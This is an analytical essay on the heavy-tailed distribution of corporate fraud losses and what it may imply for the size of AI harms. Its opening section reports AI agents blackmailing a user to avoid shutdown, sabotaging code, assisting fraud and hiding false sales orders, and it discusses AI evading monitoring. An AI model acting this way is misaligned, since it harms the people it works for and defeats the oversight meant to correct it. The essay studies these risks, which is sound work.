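# The distribution of corporate fraud losses and what it implies for the risk of AI catastrophe

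## Why fraud losses are compared with AI misbehavior, and the terms needed

Corporate fraud is deliberate deception by people inside a company, usually for money. Most frauds are small, and a few account for most of the money lost. AI misbehavior is harmful action by an AI system that its developer and user did not intend or authorize. It can resemble fraud, in that an agent trusted with resources acts against the person or firm it works for (its principal) and hides what it has done. If the harm from AI misbehavior follows the same pattern as fraud losses, the long record of fraud might contain information about AI catastrophe that the short record of AI incidents does not.

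Security specialists already treat an AI system as a possible insider. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence and security institute RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access. They note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person", and they put fraud first on their list of things insiders do. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes a similar comparison using the principal-agent problem from law and economics, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to act in your interest. Q McCallum, in an essay republished by O'Reilly, compares AI more narrowly to a rogue trader who hides losing trades and places new ones to win the money back. Nick Leeson did this at Barings Bank for three years, until losses of £800 million bankrupted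 it. McCallum's AI example is an agent that enters false sales orders, which nobody notices until a budget review or an investor's checks.

Fraud and AI misbehavior also appear to have similar causes. Compliance officers explain fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalization, known as the fraud triangle. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported experiments in which AI agents would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and Radical Compliance's *Oh Boy* (2025) pointed out that the experimenters had built all three conditions into the test. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) draws on criminology to divide the risk of losing control of AI into misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which frontier models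 sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

Some who use the analogy do so cautiously. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues its own ends, only "somewhat analogous to a human insider". It adds that if an AI agent has no motivation, the dangers that depend on scheming may never arise.

All of this work concerns why an agent turns on its principal and how to stop it, rather than how much money is lost when it does. No published work appears to use the measured sizes of corporate frauds to estimate the size of AI harms. Delegation Risk Framework's *Fidelity Insurance* does something similar, drawing on how insurers price employee theft, fraud and embezzlement for a method of pricing what it calls defection risk. But these insurance policies have coverage limits, so their premiums carry little information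 about losses above the limit, which are the losses that matter for a catastrophe.

Making this comparison therefore requires combining two separate literatures, one on the statistics of fraud and other large losses and one on AI risk. The comparison is useful because there is so little data on losses from AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, sets loss sizes by scenario because systematic claim histories do not yet exist. It cites the early years of cyber, terrorism and pandemic insurance as precedents.

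### Reference classes for AI catastrophe

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the chance or size of a new one. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post from the blog Bounded Regret, gives the usual reason for starting with past cases: most stories about the future are too specific to be probable and rely on short, simple chains of causes. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected six classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people across most tasks. They are the effect of newly capable species on other species, known threats of human extinction such as asteroids, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions, AI systems to date, and defects in consumer products. Corporate fraud is not among them. The species class gives a weighted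 average chance of extinction of about 6.7% over fifty years, more than a thousand times the roughly 0.005% from the class of known extinction threats. Critics say such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", with each side answering one class with another. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not decisive, since some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of estimates is worth knowing.

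The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a similar pair of analogies for loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably stop or correct an AI system. One is human domination of the environment, which has threatened other species. The other is computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rejects this approach, saying that AI catastrophe has no precedents or even close analogies from which to infer anything. If that is right, counting past frauds cannot give us a probability of catastrophe. Fraud could still be a well-documented example of what losses look like when trusted agents conceal what they do.

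### Frequency and severity

Frequency is the number of events in a given period or amount of use. Severity is the size of the loss from one event. Insurers estimate the two separately and then combine them, because either can change without the other. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), arguing that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

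Companies with the same number of frauds can have very different total losses. For example, three hypothetical companies each suffer ten frauds in a year. At each company, nine of the frauds cost $10,000 each, and only the cost of the tenth differs.

| Company | Frauds | Tenth fraud | Median loss | Mean loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
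| B | 10 | $1 million | $10,000 | $109,000 | $1.09 million |
| C | 10 | $1 billion | $10,000 | about $100 million | about $1 billion |

The median is the middle value when the losses are sorted by size, and the mean is the total divided by the number of losses. All three companies have the same frequency and median, yet company C loses about ten thousand times as much as company A. The mean reflects this difference, but company C's mean is not close to any of its losses, since nine are far below it and one is far above.

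A similar pattern may already be emerging in AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from single incidents appear to be rising. If so, total harm could grow even as the incident rate falls.

### Heavy tails and power laws

A distribution describes how likely losses of each size are, and its tail is the part that covers the largest ones. Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, whose tail is thin: nobody is twice as tall as the average person. A heavy tail is one in which very large values are far more common than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential curve. (Under an exponential curve, each extra million dollars of loss cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion.)

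The heavy tail that matters most for fraud is the power law. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss X exceeds some size x is

P(X > x) = (L / x)^α, for x at or above L.

Here L is the loss size above which the pattern holds, and α (alpha) is the tail index. The lower the tail index, the heavier the tail. Losses ten times as large are a thousand times rarer when α is 3, but only ten times rarer when α is 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses a slightly looser general definition, which allows an extra factor in the formula as long as the proportional change in that factor when x doubles shrinks toward zero as x grows. The power of x then still determines how quickly the far tail falls.

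Two models can give similar probabilities for ordinary losses but very different ones for extreme losses. For example, if L is $1 million and α is 1.5, the mean loss is $3 million, about 3.2% of losses exceed $10 million, and 0.1% exceed $100 million. An exponential distribution with the same threshold and mean puts 1.1% of losses above $10 million, but effectively none above $100 million (about 3 in 10^22).

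The mean of a Pareto distribution is αL / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. We can see why by sorting the losses into bands that double in size, from L to 2L, 2L to 4L, and so on. When α is exactly 1, each band has half as many losses as the band below it, but they are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. Since there are infinitely many bands, the mean is infinite. The same is true when α is below 1, because each band then adds more than the one below it. When α is above 1, the contributions shrink from band to band and add up to a finite number.

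Statisticians call a power law with α of 1 or less an infinite-mean model. Chen and Wang give the example of dividing 1 by a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. The results follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1, so half are below 2 and one in a hundred is above 100. Their average never settles at a fixed value. It is typically around 9 after a thousand draws and around 16 after a million, because an occasional huge result raises it, while the median stays at about 2.

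Real losses are finite because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang acknowledge this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better, though an upper bound on losses does change the calculations. They list such models for earthquakes, nuclear accidents and cyber losses, among others. The estimated tail index they cite for detected corporate fraud, 0.65, is also below 1, which implies an infinite mean. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done about extreme risks. It also warns that if the tail is heavy enough, an insurer that sells more policies adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums to pay for it.

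### The share of losses that the largest events hold

The tail index also fixes how concentrated the losses are, provided that it is above 1. Take the largest 20% of events. The formula for P(X > x) gives the size at which this group begins: it is the x for which (L / x)^α equals 0.2, or 5^(1/α) times L. Adding up all losses above that size and dividing by the total leaves a short expression:

share of the largest 20% = 0.2^(1 − 1/α).

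When α is 1.5, the exponent is one third. The cube root of 0.2 is about 0.58, so the largest fifth of events account for about 58% of the losses. Replacing 0.2 with 0.01 gives the share for the largest 1%.

| Tail index α | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of largest 20% | Share of largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 L | 1.5 L | 34% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 L | 3 L | 58% | 22% |
| 1.16 | 1.8 L | 7.3 L | 80% | 53% |
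| 1 or less | 2 L or more | infinite | no fixed share | no fixed share |

The row for 1.16 corresponds to the "80/20 rule". As the tail grows heavier, the mean and the concentration change a great deal, but the median hardly changes. The shares exclude the many small losses below the threshold L.

The formula fails when α is 1 or less. At 1, the exponent is zero and the share comes out at 100%, which is impossible because the other 80% of events also cause losses. Below 1, the share exceeds 100%. The formula fails because it divides by the total loss, and in an infinite-mean model the average loss per event is infinite.

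Any actual list of losses has a finite total, so an analyst can always calculate the largest fifth's share. In an infinite-mean model, however, that share depends on the list's length. In Chen and Wang's example of dividing 1 by a random number, the largest fifth of the results typically makes up about 82% of the total after a thousand draws and about 90% after a million, and its share approaches 100% as the list grows. If fraud has a tail index as low as 0.65, any figure for the share of losses caused by the largest fifth of frauds applies only to the cases used to calculate it, and a longer record would probably give a higher figure.

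## How large fraud losses are and how heavy their tail is

The tail index of 0.65 comes from accounting fraud at companies that later corrected their accounts. Other fraud data give higher values, some above 1, so it is unclear whether fraud losses require an infinite-mean model. All of the data have a heavy tail. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure fraud size differently. The usual methods can also give an index below 1 even when the mean is finite.

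### Four measures of the size of a fraud

The "size" of a fraud can mean any of the following:

- the amount misstated, which is the gap between the figures a company published and the correct ones
- the money taken, which is what the fraudsters removed for themselves
- the fall in equity value, which is what shareholders lose when the share price drops
- the harm to everyone else, including lenders, employees, suppliers and customers

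Different measures of the loss from a single fraud can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. WorldCom, an American telephone company, misstated about $11 billion, partly by recording running costs as investments. These false entries did not take any money out of the company, but its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had also borrowed about $400 million from it. WorldCom's shares were worth more than $100 billion at their peak in 1999. They lost nearly all of that value during a general collapse in telecommunications shares, before the company disclosed the fraud in June 2002. The loss to shareholders is therefore enormous if we count from the peak, but small if we count from the day before the disclosure.

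WorldCom filed for bankruptcy the following month with $103.9 billion in assets, according to a ranking of the largest bankruptcies in a MyEducator textbook. That figure is the size of the company, though people sometimes quote figures like it as the size of the fraud.

The same textbook notes that a company's market value usually falls by much more than the amount of the fraud, because investors expect fines and legal costs and stop trusting the managers. At large US companies, equity falls by about 25% on average when a fraud comes to light. Not all of this is a loss to society, because some of the fall only removes value that the false accounts had added, and the people who sold at the inflated price gained what later buyers lost.

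It is also hard to say when the fall begins and ends. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* compiled the histories of 1,099 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action between 1978 and 2011. The cases involved an average of 9.5 pieces of news each, such as press releases, lawsuits and settlements. A researcher who measures the change in share price on the day of only one of these will miss part of the loss.

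Estimates of total losses depend just as much on the measure. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) cites estimates that false reporting cost shareholders between $0.83 trillion and $1.14 trillion in 2021. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), gives a much larger figure of $5.5 trillion a year worldwide. ACFE multiplied gross world product by 5%, the share of revenue that its members think organizations lose to fraud. This is a weak basis for a total, because the 5% is an opinion and gross world product is not the same as revenue.

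### What the ACFE survey shows

ACFE's data on individual cases are more useful. Its members described 2,402 frauds that people committed against their employers, in 143 countries and territories, all investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000 and the mean was $1,457,000, about fourteen times the median. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, a quarter cost $600,000 or more, and 20% cost at least $1 million.

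The median loss varies widely with the kind of fraud and who commits it. Theft or misuse of the employer's assets occurred in 90% of cases, with a median loss of $100,000. Financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately falsifies the company's accounts, occurred in only 6% of cases, but its median loss was $1 million. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees.

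For its survey, ACFE asked each member for the largest case he or she had investigated in the period. Since 59% of the members had investigated more than five cases in the past two years, the sample contains more large frauds than a random selection would. The survey also combines two of the four measures. For financial statement fraud, ACFE recorded the amount misstated, because the losses are spread among many people and are hard to estimate. For other frauds, it recorded the employer's loss.

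Most importantly for the tail, ACFE winsorized the data before calculating the mean and the total, replacing every loss in the top 2.5% with the loss at the 97.5th percentile and doing the equivalent at the bottom. It did this partly to prevent anyone from identifying very large cases. The replacement understates the losses from the roughly 60 largest frauds, so the true mean must be higher than $1,457,000. The total of more than $3.4 billion, about a third of WorldCom's misstatement alone, is too low for the same reason.

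### Lognormal and power-law tails

A mean fourteen times the median might seem to require a power law. It doesn't, because a lognormal distribution can produce the same gap. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. Its tail is heavy by the definition used here, but its mean is always finite. The spread of the logarithm, σ (sigma), determines how far the mean lies above the median:

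mean / median = e^(σ²/2).

If we ignore the trimming, the ACFE figures give a σ of about 2.3. A lognormal curve with that σ and a median of $104,000 puts 16% of cases above $1 million, while ACFE reports 20%. If we allow for the trimming, σ rises to about 2.7, and the curve matches the reported 20% and puts the lower and upper quartiles at about $17,000 and $650,000, close to the reported $22,000 and $600,000. The untrimmed mean would then be about $4.1 million, almost three times the published one.

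A lognormal curve fits the published figures well, and the survey alone cannot establish a power law. But the choice of curve greatly affects estimates for the largest frauds. The table compares the two lognormal curves with two power laws that start from the 20% of cases above $1 million. One power law uses the index of 0.65 from accounting fraud, and the other uses 1.2, which is about what a recent study found for internal fraud at a bank.

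| Curve | Above $1 million | Above $100 million | Above $1 billion | Above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, ignoring the trimming | 16% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Lognormal, allowing for the trimming | 20% | 1 in 180 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 5 million |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 20% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Power law, α = 0.65 | 20% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 9,000 |

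The better-fitting lognormal and the power law with an index of 0.65 give probabilities of a loss above $100 million that differ by less than a factor of two. The difference grows to a factor of six at $1 billion and about 600 at $100 billion. In a sample of 2,402 cases, we would expect about one fraud above $1 billion under the lognormal and about five under the power law. We can't tell from ACFE's mean and total which is closer, because the trimming removes the largest losses, where the two distributions differ most.

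The table also shows that knowing the tail is a power law is of little use without knowing the index. With an index of 1.2, frauds above $1 billion are rarer than under the lognormal curve. The power law overtakes the lognormal only at around $100 billion, which is more than almost any company could lose.

### Accounting fraud relative to company size

Cheynel and colleagues used restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. They kept 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 from Audit Analytics, a commercial database. Many restatements correct honest mistakes, so the researchers tried to select those that probably corrected deliberate manipulation, based on signs of fraud, investigations by the SEC or the company's board, and whether the error affected accounts that record the main business, such as sales. They kept only misstatements that had increased annual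 net income, at companies with more than $1 million in assets.

The size of each misstatement was measured as the sum of the misstated earnings divided by the company's total assets before the period it later restated. These ratios had a tail index of 0.65. The largest 20% of misstatements made up 92.0% of the total. Statistical tests did not reject a power law.

That last result means only that the data are compatible with a power law, and they could also be compatible with other curves. The concentration of losses doesn't show that they follow a power law either. A lognormal distribution with a σ of 2.25 also puts 92% of the total in the largest 20% of cases, and the lognormal curve that fits the ACFE survey puts 97% there.

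Dividing by assets makes companies of different sizes comparable, but it also changes which frauds count as extreme. WorldCom's $11 billion fraud was about a tenth of its assets when it went bankrupt. A company with $5 million in assets that overstates its profits by $2.5 million has a ratio of 50%, almost five times WorldCom's, even though the dollar amount is more than 4,000 times smaller.

An index of 0.65 for the ratios doesn't imply an index of 0.65 for dollars. The dollar loss is the ratio multiplied by the company's assets, and company sizes also follow a power law, with an index of about 1, as Chen and Wang note. If the ratio were independent of company size, the heavier tail would dominate and the index for dollars would also be 0.65. But very high ratios are probably more common at very small companies, where a modest sum can exceed everything the company owns. The largest dollar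 losses would then mostly come from frauds with moderate ratios at giant companies, and the index for dollars would be closer to 1. The 0.65 is therefore good evidence that some frauds are enormous relative to the company, but weaker evidence about the largest dollar losses.

### Losses at banks

Banks record their losses in currency rather than as a share of assets. Regulators require them to hold capital against operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. Internal fraud is one of seven types of operational risk event and includes embezzlement, unauthorized trading and intentional misreporting.

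The best-known analysis of these losses is Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, a 2004 working paper from the Bank of Italy. It uses data collected in 2002 by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. The data cover more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, sorted into eight lines of business. Moscadelli's tail indices for these lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but Chen and Wang report that only two were significantly below it at the 95% confidence level. For the other four, the data do not exclude a finite mean. The figures show that heavy tails are common in banking, but they do not provide a tail index for fraud itself because they combine fraud with all other operational losses.

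Under an infinite-mean model, one loss can exceed everything a bank has set aside for all the others. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin called this the "one loss causes ruin problem" in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*. (LDA, the loss distribution approach, is a bank's way of combining the frequency and severity of losses.) They also questioned how well extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, works on such data.

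In *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models*, Bee and Santi (2025) analysed the internal fraud losses of the Italian bank UniCredit from January 2005 to June 2014. The largest was €7 million, and only 17 exceeded €500,000. Their tests clearly rejected both a lognormal curve and a generalized Pareto curve (which behaves like a power law for large losses), but not a mixture of the two.

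In the fitted mixture, 43% of losses belong to the lognormal part, with a median of about €4,500. The other 57% belong to the Pareto part, with a median of about €29,000 and a tail index of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). This estimate implies a finite mean, though at the lower end of the interval the mean is only just finite.

Bee and Santi also estimated the loss that only one case in 200 exceeds. It was €1.7 million in the data and €2.0 million under the mixture, but only €0.6 million under the lognormal curve, which falls too quickly to account for the largest losses. This is the best evidence against treating all fraud losses as lognormal. A lognormal curve fits the ACFE figures well, but those are only a few summary statistics, and a curve can match them and still be wrong about the largest cases.

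### How reliable the tail indices are

To estimate a tail index, a researcher has to decide where the tail begins. The most common method, the Hill estimator, uses only losses above a chosen threshold. It divides each loss by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm, averages the results, and divides 1 by that average. Chen and Wang suggest setting the threshold so that 1% to 5% of losses exceed it. They recommend plotting the estimate for many thresholds and looking for a range of thresholds where it is stable, although some data sets have no such range.

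We can see how much the threshold matters by applying the method to the lognormal curve that fits the ACFE survey. This curve is not a power law, and its mean is finite. With unlimited data from it, the Hill estimator would give these values:

| Threshold | Share of cases above it | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 0.66 |
| $9 million | 5% | 0.88 |
| $57 million | 1% | 1.09 |

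The estimate rises with the threshold because a lognormal tail becomes thinner relative to a power law at higher values. A researcher using the top 20% of cases would get 0.66 and might conclude that the mean is infinite. Even within the range that Chen and Wang suggest, the estimate goes from below 1 to above 1. The close match with the accounting fraud estimate of 0.65 is partly a coincidence, since that estimate comes from different data and a procedure that selects the threshold statistically. Still, the example shows that an estimated index of about 0.65 can come from a distribution with a finite mean.

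Combining different kinds of fraud can also make a tail look heavy. *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025) gives an example from liability insurance. Each policyholder's losses follow an exponential curve, which has a thin tail, but the insurer does not know the average loss θ (theta) for a given policyholder. Suppose that 1/θ itself varies across policyholders according to an exponential curve with a mean of 1. The probability that a loss Y from a randomly chosen policyholder exceeds y is then

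P(Y > y) = 1 / (1 + y).

For large y this is a power law with an index of 1, so its mean is infinite, even though each policyholder's mean loss is finite. The heavy tail comes entirely from differences between policyholders, a few of whom have very large average losses.

Fraud data combine unlike cases. The ACFE survey includes both clerks who steal cash and executives who falsify accounts, and the median loss differs about tenfold between employees and executives. This mixing makes it risky to extend the loss curve beyond the data, although the heavy tail still matters because the large frauds are real. If fraud consists of a few groups that each have a thin tail, the combined curve can resemble a power law up to the typical loss in the group with the largest losses, then fall off quickly. It would continue beyond that point only if another group, so far unobserved, had even larger losses.

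Another difficulty is that very few cases lie in the far tail. The standard error of the Hill estimator is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. If the true index is 1 and 50 losses lie above the threshold, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.3. The mean is finite at one end of that range and infinite at the other. *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026), which models internal fraud with data that imitate a large bank's losses, warns that extreme events can significantly change the estimated parameters. Bee and Santi's interval for the loss that one case in 200 exceeds is accordingly wide, from €0.6 million to €5.4 million.

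The tail index may not be constant. *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (2019) examined another category of UniCredit's losses, those connected with clients, products and business practices. A test firmly rejected the assumption of a constant index, and the tail was heavier during the financial and euro crises of 2008 to 2011. These losses were not internal fraud, but if fraud behaves similarly, a single index estimated over a decade or more is an average over periods with different risks.

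The evidence supports a tail index somewhere around 1 for large fraud losses in dollars, but it is too uncertain to show whether the index is above or below 1. Values of 0.65 and 1.2 are both plausible, though frauds above $1 billion would be more than 40 times as frequent with an index of 0.65 as with 1.2.

### Fraud that nobody detects

All these data sets contain only detected frauds. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen helps estimate how many go undetected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, whose accounting fraud came to light in late 2001. Its other clients then had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists began to examine them closely. Earlier evidence suggests that these companies were no more fraudulent than others. If the extra scrutiny uncovered three times as many existing frauds at Andersen's clients as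 at similar companies, normal scrutiny would detect at most one fraud in three.

The best estimate from this comparison is about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This is an upper bound, because some frauds probably went undetected even under the closer scrutiny. The "frauds" include alleged ones, since most such cases end in a settlement without a court establishing intent.

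If detection does not depend on size, the true number of frauds is three times the detected number at every size, and the shape of the curve is unchanged. But larger frauds may be easier to detect, because they leave bigger gaps in the accounts and attract more attention. If a fraud ten times as large were twice as likely to be detected, the index among all frauds would be about 0.3 higher than among detected ones, so an observed 0.65 would correspond to a true value of about 0.95.

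This correction cannot apply to the whole tail, because the chance of detection cannot exceed 100%. If that chance starts at one in three and doubles with each tenfold increase in fraud size, it reaches 100% at about 40 times the starting size. Above that point every fraud is detected, so the observed index is the true one.

The share of frauds that are very large does change. For example, suppose that people detect every fraud above $1 million but only one fraud in three overall, and that the ACFE cases are typical of detected frauds. Then about 7% of all frauds would exceed $1 million, instead of 20%. With an index of 0.65, about 1 in 1,300 would exceed $1 billion, instead of 1 in 450. The number of billion-dollar frauds per year would be the same, because the undetected frauds are all $1 million or less.

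The true tail could also be heavier than the observed one. Large frauds often involve senior people, who can override the controls that would catch an ordinary employee, so these frauds may stay hidden more often. The Andersen comparison slightly supports the view that serious frauds are easier to detect. Its estimated detection rate is 52% for misconduct serious enough to lead to SEC enforcement, against 34% for accounting restatements in general. But the two categories also differ in who does the detecting, and the estimates count each case equally, however much money it involved.

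## Why some frauds grow so large

Fraud losses can follow a power law simply because frauds keep growing until someone discovers them. This requires each fraud to grow in proportion to its size, so that one twice as large adds twice as much each month, and discovery to come at a random time. *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) shows that this combination gives power-law tails in incomes, city populations, surnames and file sizes. The paper does not discuss fraud, but its derivation applies directly.

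### Growth until discovery

Suppose that a fraud starts at size L and grows at a constant rate g. After a time t its size is

X(t) = L e^(gt).

Suppose also that the chance of discovery in the next month is the same however long the fraud has lasted. If d is the rate of discovery, the chance that the fraud is still hidden at time t is e^(−dt). Discovery ends the fraud, so its final size is its size at that time.

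A fraud exceeds some size x only if it stays hidden long enough to reach x. Setting L e^(gt) equal to x gives the time this takes, which is ln(x/L) / g. The chance of staying hidden that long is

P(X > x) = e^(−d ln(x/L) / g) = (L / x)^(d/g).

This is the Pareto formula with a tail index of α = d/g. The two rates are easier to picture as times. A fraud doubles in a time of ln 2 / g, and half of all frauds come to light within a time of ln 2 / d, so

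α = doubling time / time in which half of all frauds come to light.

If frauds double in size in the time it takes to catch half of them, α is 1. If they double faster, α is below 1 and the mean is infinite. The formula holds for any harm that grows until someone stops it, including harm from an AI system.

For illustration, if half of all frauds come to light within 12 months, which is the median duration in ACFE's survey, then an index of 0.65 implies that frauds double in size about every eight months.

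| Doubling time | Tail index α | Frauds that grow a thousandfold | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 months | 0.65 | 1 in 90 | 6.5 years |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| 14.4 months | 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 12 years |

The eight-month doubling time combines an index for accounting fraud with a duration from a survey made up mostly of thefts, so it is not a real estimate. The financial statement frauds in ACFE's data lasted a median of 24 months, which would imply a doubling time of nearly 16 months.

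A constant discovery rate is at least roughly realistic. If the rate were constant and half of all frauds came to light within 12 months, 29% would end within six months and 3% would last more than five years. ACFE's figures are 33% and 5%.

Growth does not have to be steady either. If frauds grew by random percentages and all came to light at the same age, their sizes would be lognormal. As *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) explains, the power law appears when the ages vary exponentially. For random growth, Reed and Hughes give α as the positive solution of

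½σ²α² + (μ − ½σ²)α − d = 0,

where μ is the growth rate of the average size and σ measures the random fluctuations. If μ equals d, the solution is 1 whatever the value of σ. Otherwise, fluctuations move α closer to 1. In the example with an index of 0.65, a σ of 1 per year would raise it to 0.74. Random growth therefore makes extreme indices less extreme, but it cannot turn an infinite mean into a finite one.

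The discovery rate and the growth rate may also change as a fraud grows. The tail index at any given size is then the ratio of the discovery rate to the growth rate at that size. To explain a heavy tail, we need a reason why large frauds keep growing quickly or why their discovery stays slow.

### Managers who learn that nobody is checking

Cheynel and colleagues attribute the growth of frauds to learning. In their model, a manager inflates earnings for personal gain without knowing whether the monitor, such as an auditor, is effective. Only an effective monitor can detect fraud, and the penalty it imposes rises more than proportionally with the fraud's size. The manager starts with a small fraud, partly to find out what kind of monitor she faces. Each period without detection makes her more confident that the monitor is ineffective, so she commits a larger fraud.

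In a simplified version, suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that her monitor is effective, and that effective monitors catch half of the remaining frauds each year. By Bayes' rule, her estimate falls to 1 in 3 after one year without detection, 1 in 5 after two, 1 in 9 after three and 1 in 17 after four. Suppose also that her gain is proportional to the size of the fraud and the penalty is proportional to its square. If she weighs only the current gain against the expected penalty, the best size for her fraud is inversely proportional to her perceived chance of getting caught. That chance eventually halves every year, so the fraud doubles every year. Since effective monitors also catch half of the remaining frauds each year, the doubling time equals the discovery time and α is 1.

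According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024), the full model gives the same index, 1. The measured index for restatements is 0.65, which implies that about one fraud in 90 grows a thousandfold, compared with one in 1,000 under the model. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. If the true index were 1, an estimate as low as 0.65 would be unlikely with more than about 30 misstatements above the threshold, and the sample contains 1,173 in all.

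A less steep penalty could explain the difference. In the simplified version, the tail index equals the penalty's exponent minus 1, so a penalty proportional to size to the power of 1.65 would give an index of 0.65. But this exponent is chosen to produce 0.65, so the agreement is not evidence for the model. The index might also reflect something other than learning, such as a mixture of kinds of fraud. The model explains why the tail is heavy better than it explains the exact index.

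Cheynel and colleagues report that their empirical analyses support both the escalation and the learning behind it. They also derive two surprising results for policy.

More intense detection can increase fraud, because it helps the manager recognize an ineffective monitor sooner. In the simplified version of the model, suppose effective monitors catch half of all frauds within six months instead of twelve. The manager starts with a fraud half as large, but she also learns twice as fast whether her monitor is effective. If it is ineffective, her fraud becomes larger than it would have been under slower detection after about 15 months, and after three years it is 3.6 times as large. Among the frauds that effective monitors catch, the tail index is still 1, because growth and discovery are both twice as fast.

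The other result is that ignoring frauds below some threshold can prevent large ones, if the punishment above the threshold is steep enough. A manager who stays below the threshold learns nothing about the monitor from escaping detection, because even an effective monitor would have ignored her. To learn more, she has to exceed the threshold and risk the steep punishment. Small frauds go unpunished under this policy, so it would do little to deter people who only want to steal small amounts.

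### How monitors respond

In that model the monitor's quality is fixed, and only the manager's opinion of it changes. In *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020), the monitor does not know her own ability and must keep investing effort to maintain it. She could prevent manipulation forever, but doing so is never worth the effort to her. While her reputation is high, the manager behaves honestly, which leaves her nothing to detect and no reward to earn. She therefore stops investing, and her ability tends to decay. Once her reputation has fallen far enough, the manager begins to manipulate and she starts investing again. If she still detects nothing, she concludes that she is probably bad at the job and gives up.

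In this model, the true discovery rate falls as a fraud continues, which makes long frauds more common. The model does not explain why these frauds grow so steeply, because it caps the amount of manipulation at any moment.

It does suggest replacing monitors regularly as a remedy, because a manager gains less from discouraging a monitor who will soon leave. Marinovic and Szydlowski cite limits of nine years for board members in the UK and twelve in France. Those limits are longer than almost all the frauds in ACFE's survey, although a fraud can begin late in a director's term.

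The discovery rate can also fall because fraudsters get better at hiding the fraud. In the model in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Fraud*, firms put increasing effort into concealment as long as practice makes that effort more effective. The slight excess of frauds lasting over five years in ACFE's data is consistent with a falling discovery rate, but it is equally consistent with each fraud having its own constant rate, since the well-hidden ones would be discovered last.

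*Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reaches a different conclusion by assuming that regulators respond to the size of a fraud. In its model, accumulated fraud makes investors less certain of a company's true position, so they give less weight to its past reports and more to new ones. This makes inflating the next report more profitable. The same uncertainty makes detection more valuable to the regulator, who spends more on it. Fraud grows while scrutiny is light, attracts more scrutiny, and eventually stops being profitable. Similarly, in quarterly data, the amount of fraud first rises and then falls as uncertainty increases.

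If larger frauds are discovered faster and grow more slowly, the tail index rises with size, and the largest frauds would be rarer than a power law fitted to smaller ones predicts. However, measured detection rates differ only slightly. From 1999 to 2017, about 0.7% of firms in the lowest third of uncertainty had a fraud detected each quarter, compared with 0.9% in the higher thirds. These rates include honest firms, so we cannot put them directly into the formula for α, but they give little sign that scrutiny increases sharply as fraud accumulates.

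Fang and colleagues also disagree with Cheynel and colleagues about the effect of leaving small frauds alone. In Fang and colleagues' model, when the regulator concentrates on the most fraudulent company, managers at other companies become bolder, and their frauds grow until one of them is the next target. Whether this effect outweighs the one Cheynel and colleagues describe depends on whether managers expect severe punishment once their frauds become large. Fang and colleagues estimate that penalties are already nearly three times the size of the detected fraud, yet fraud persists.

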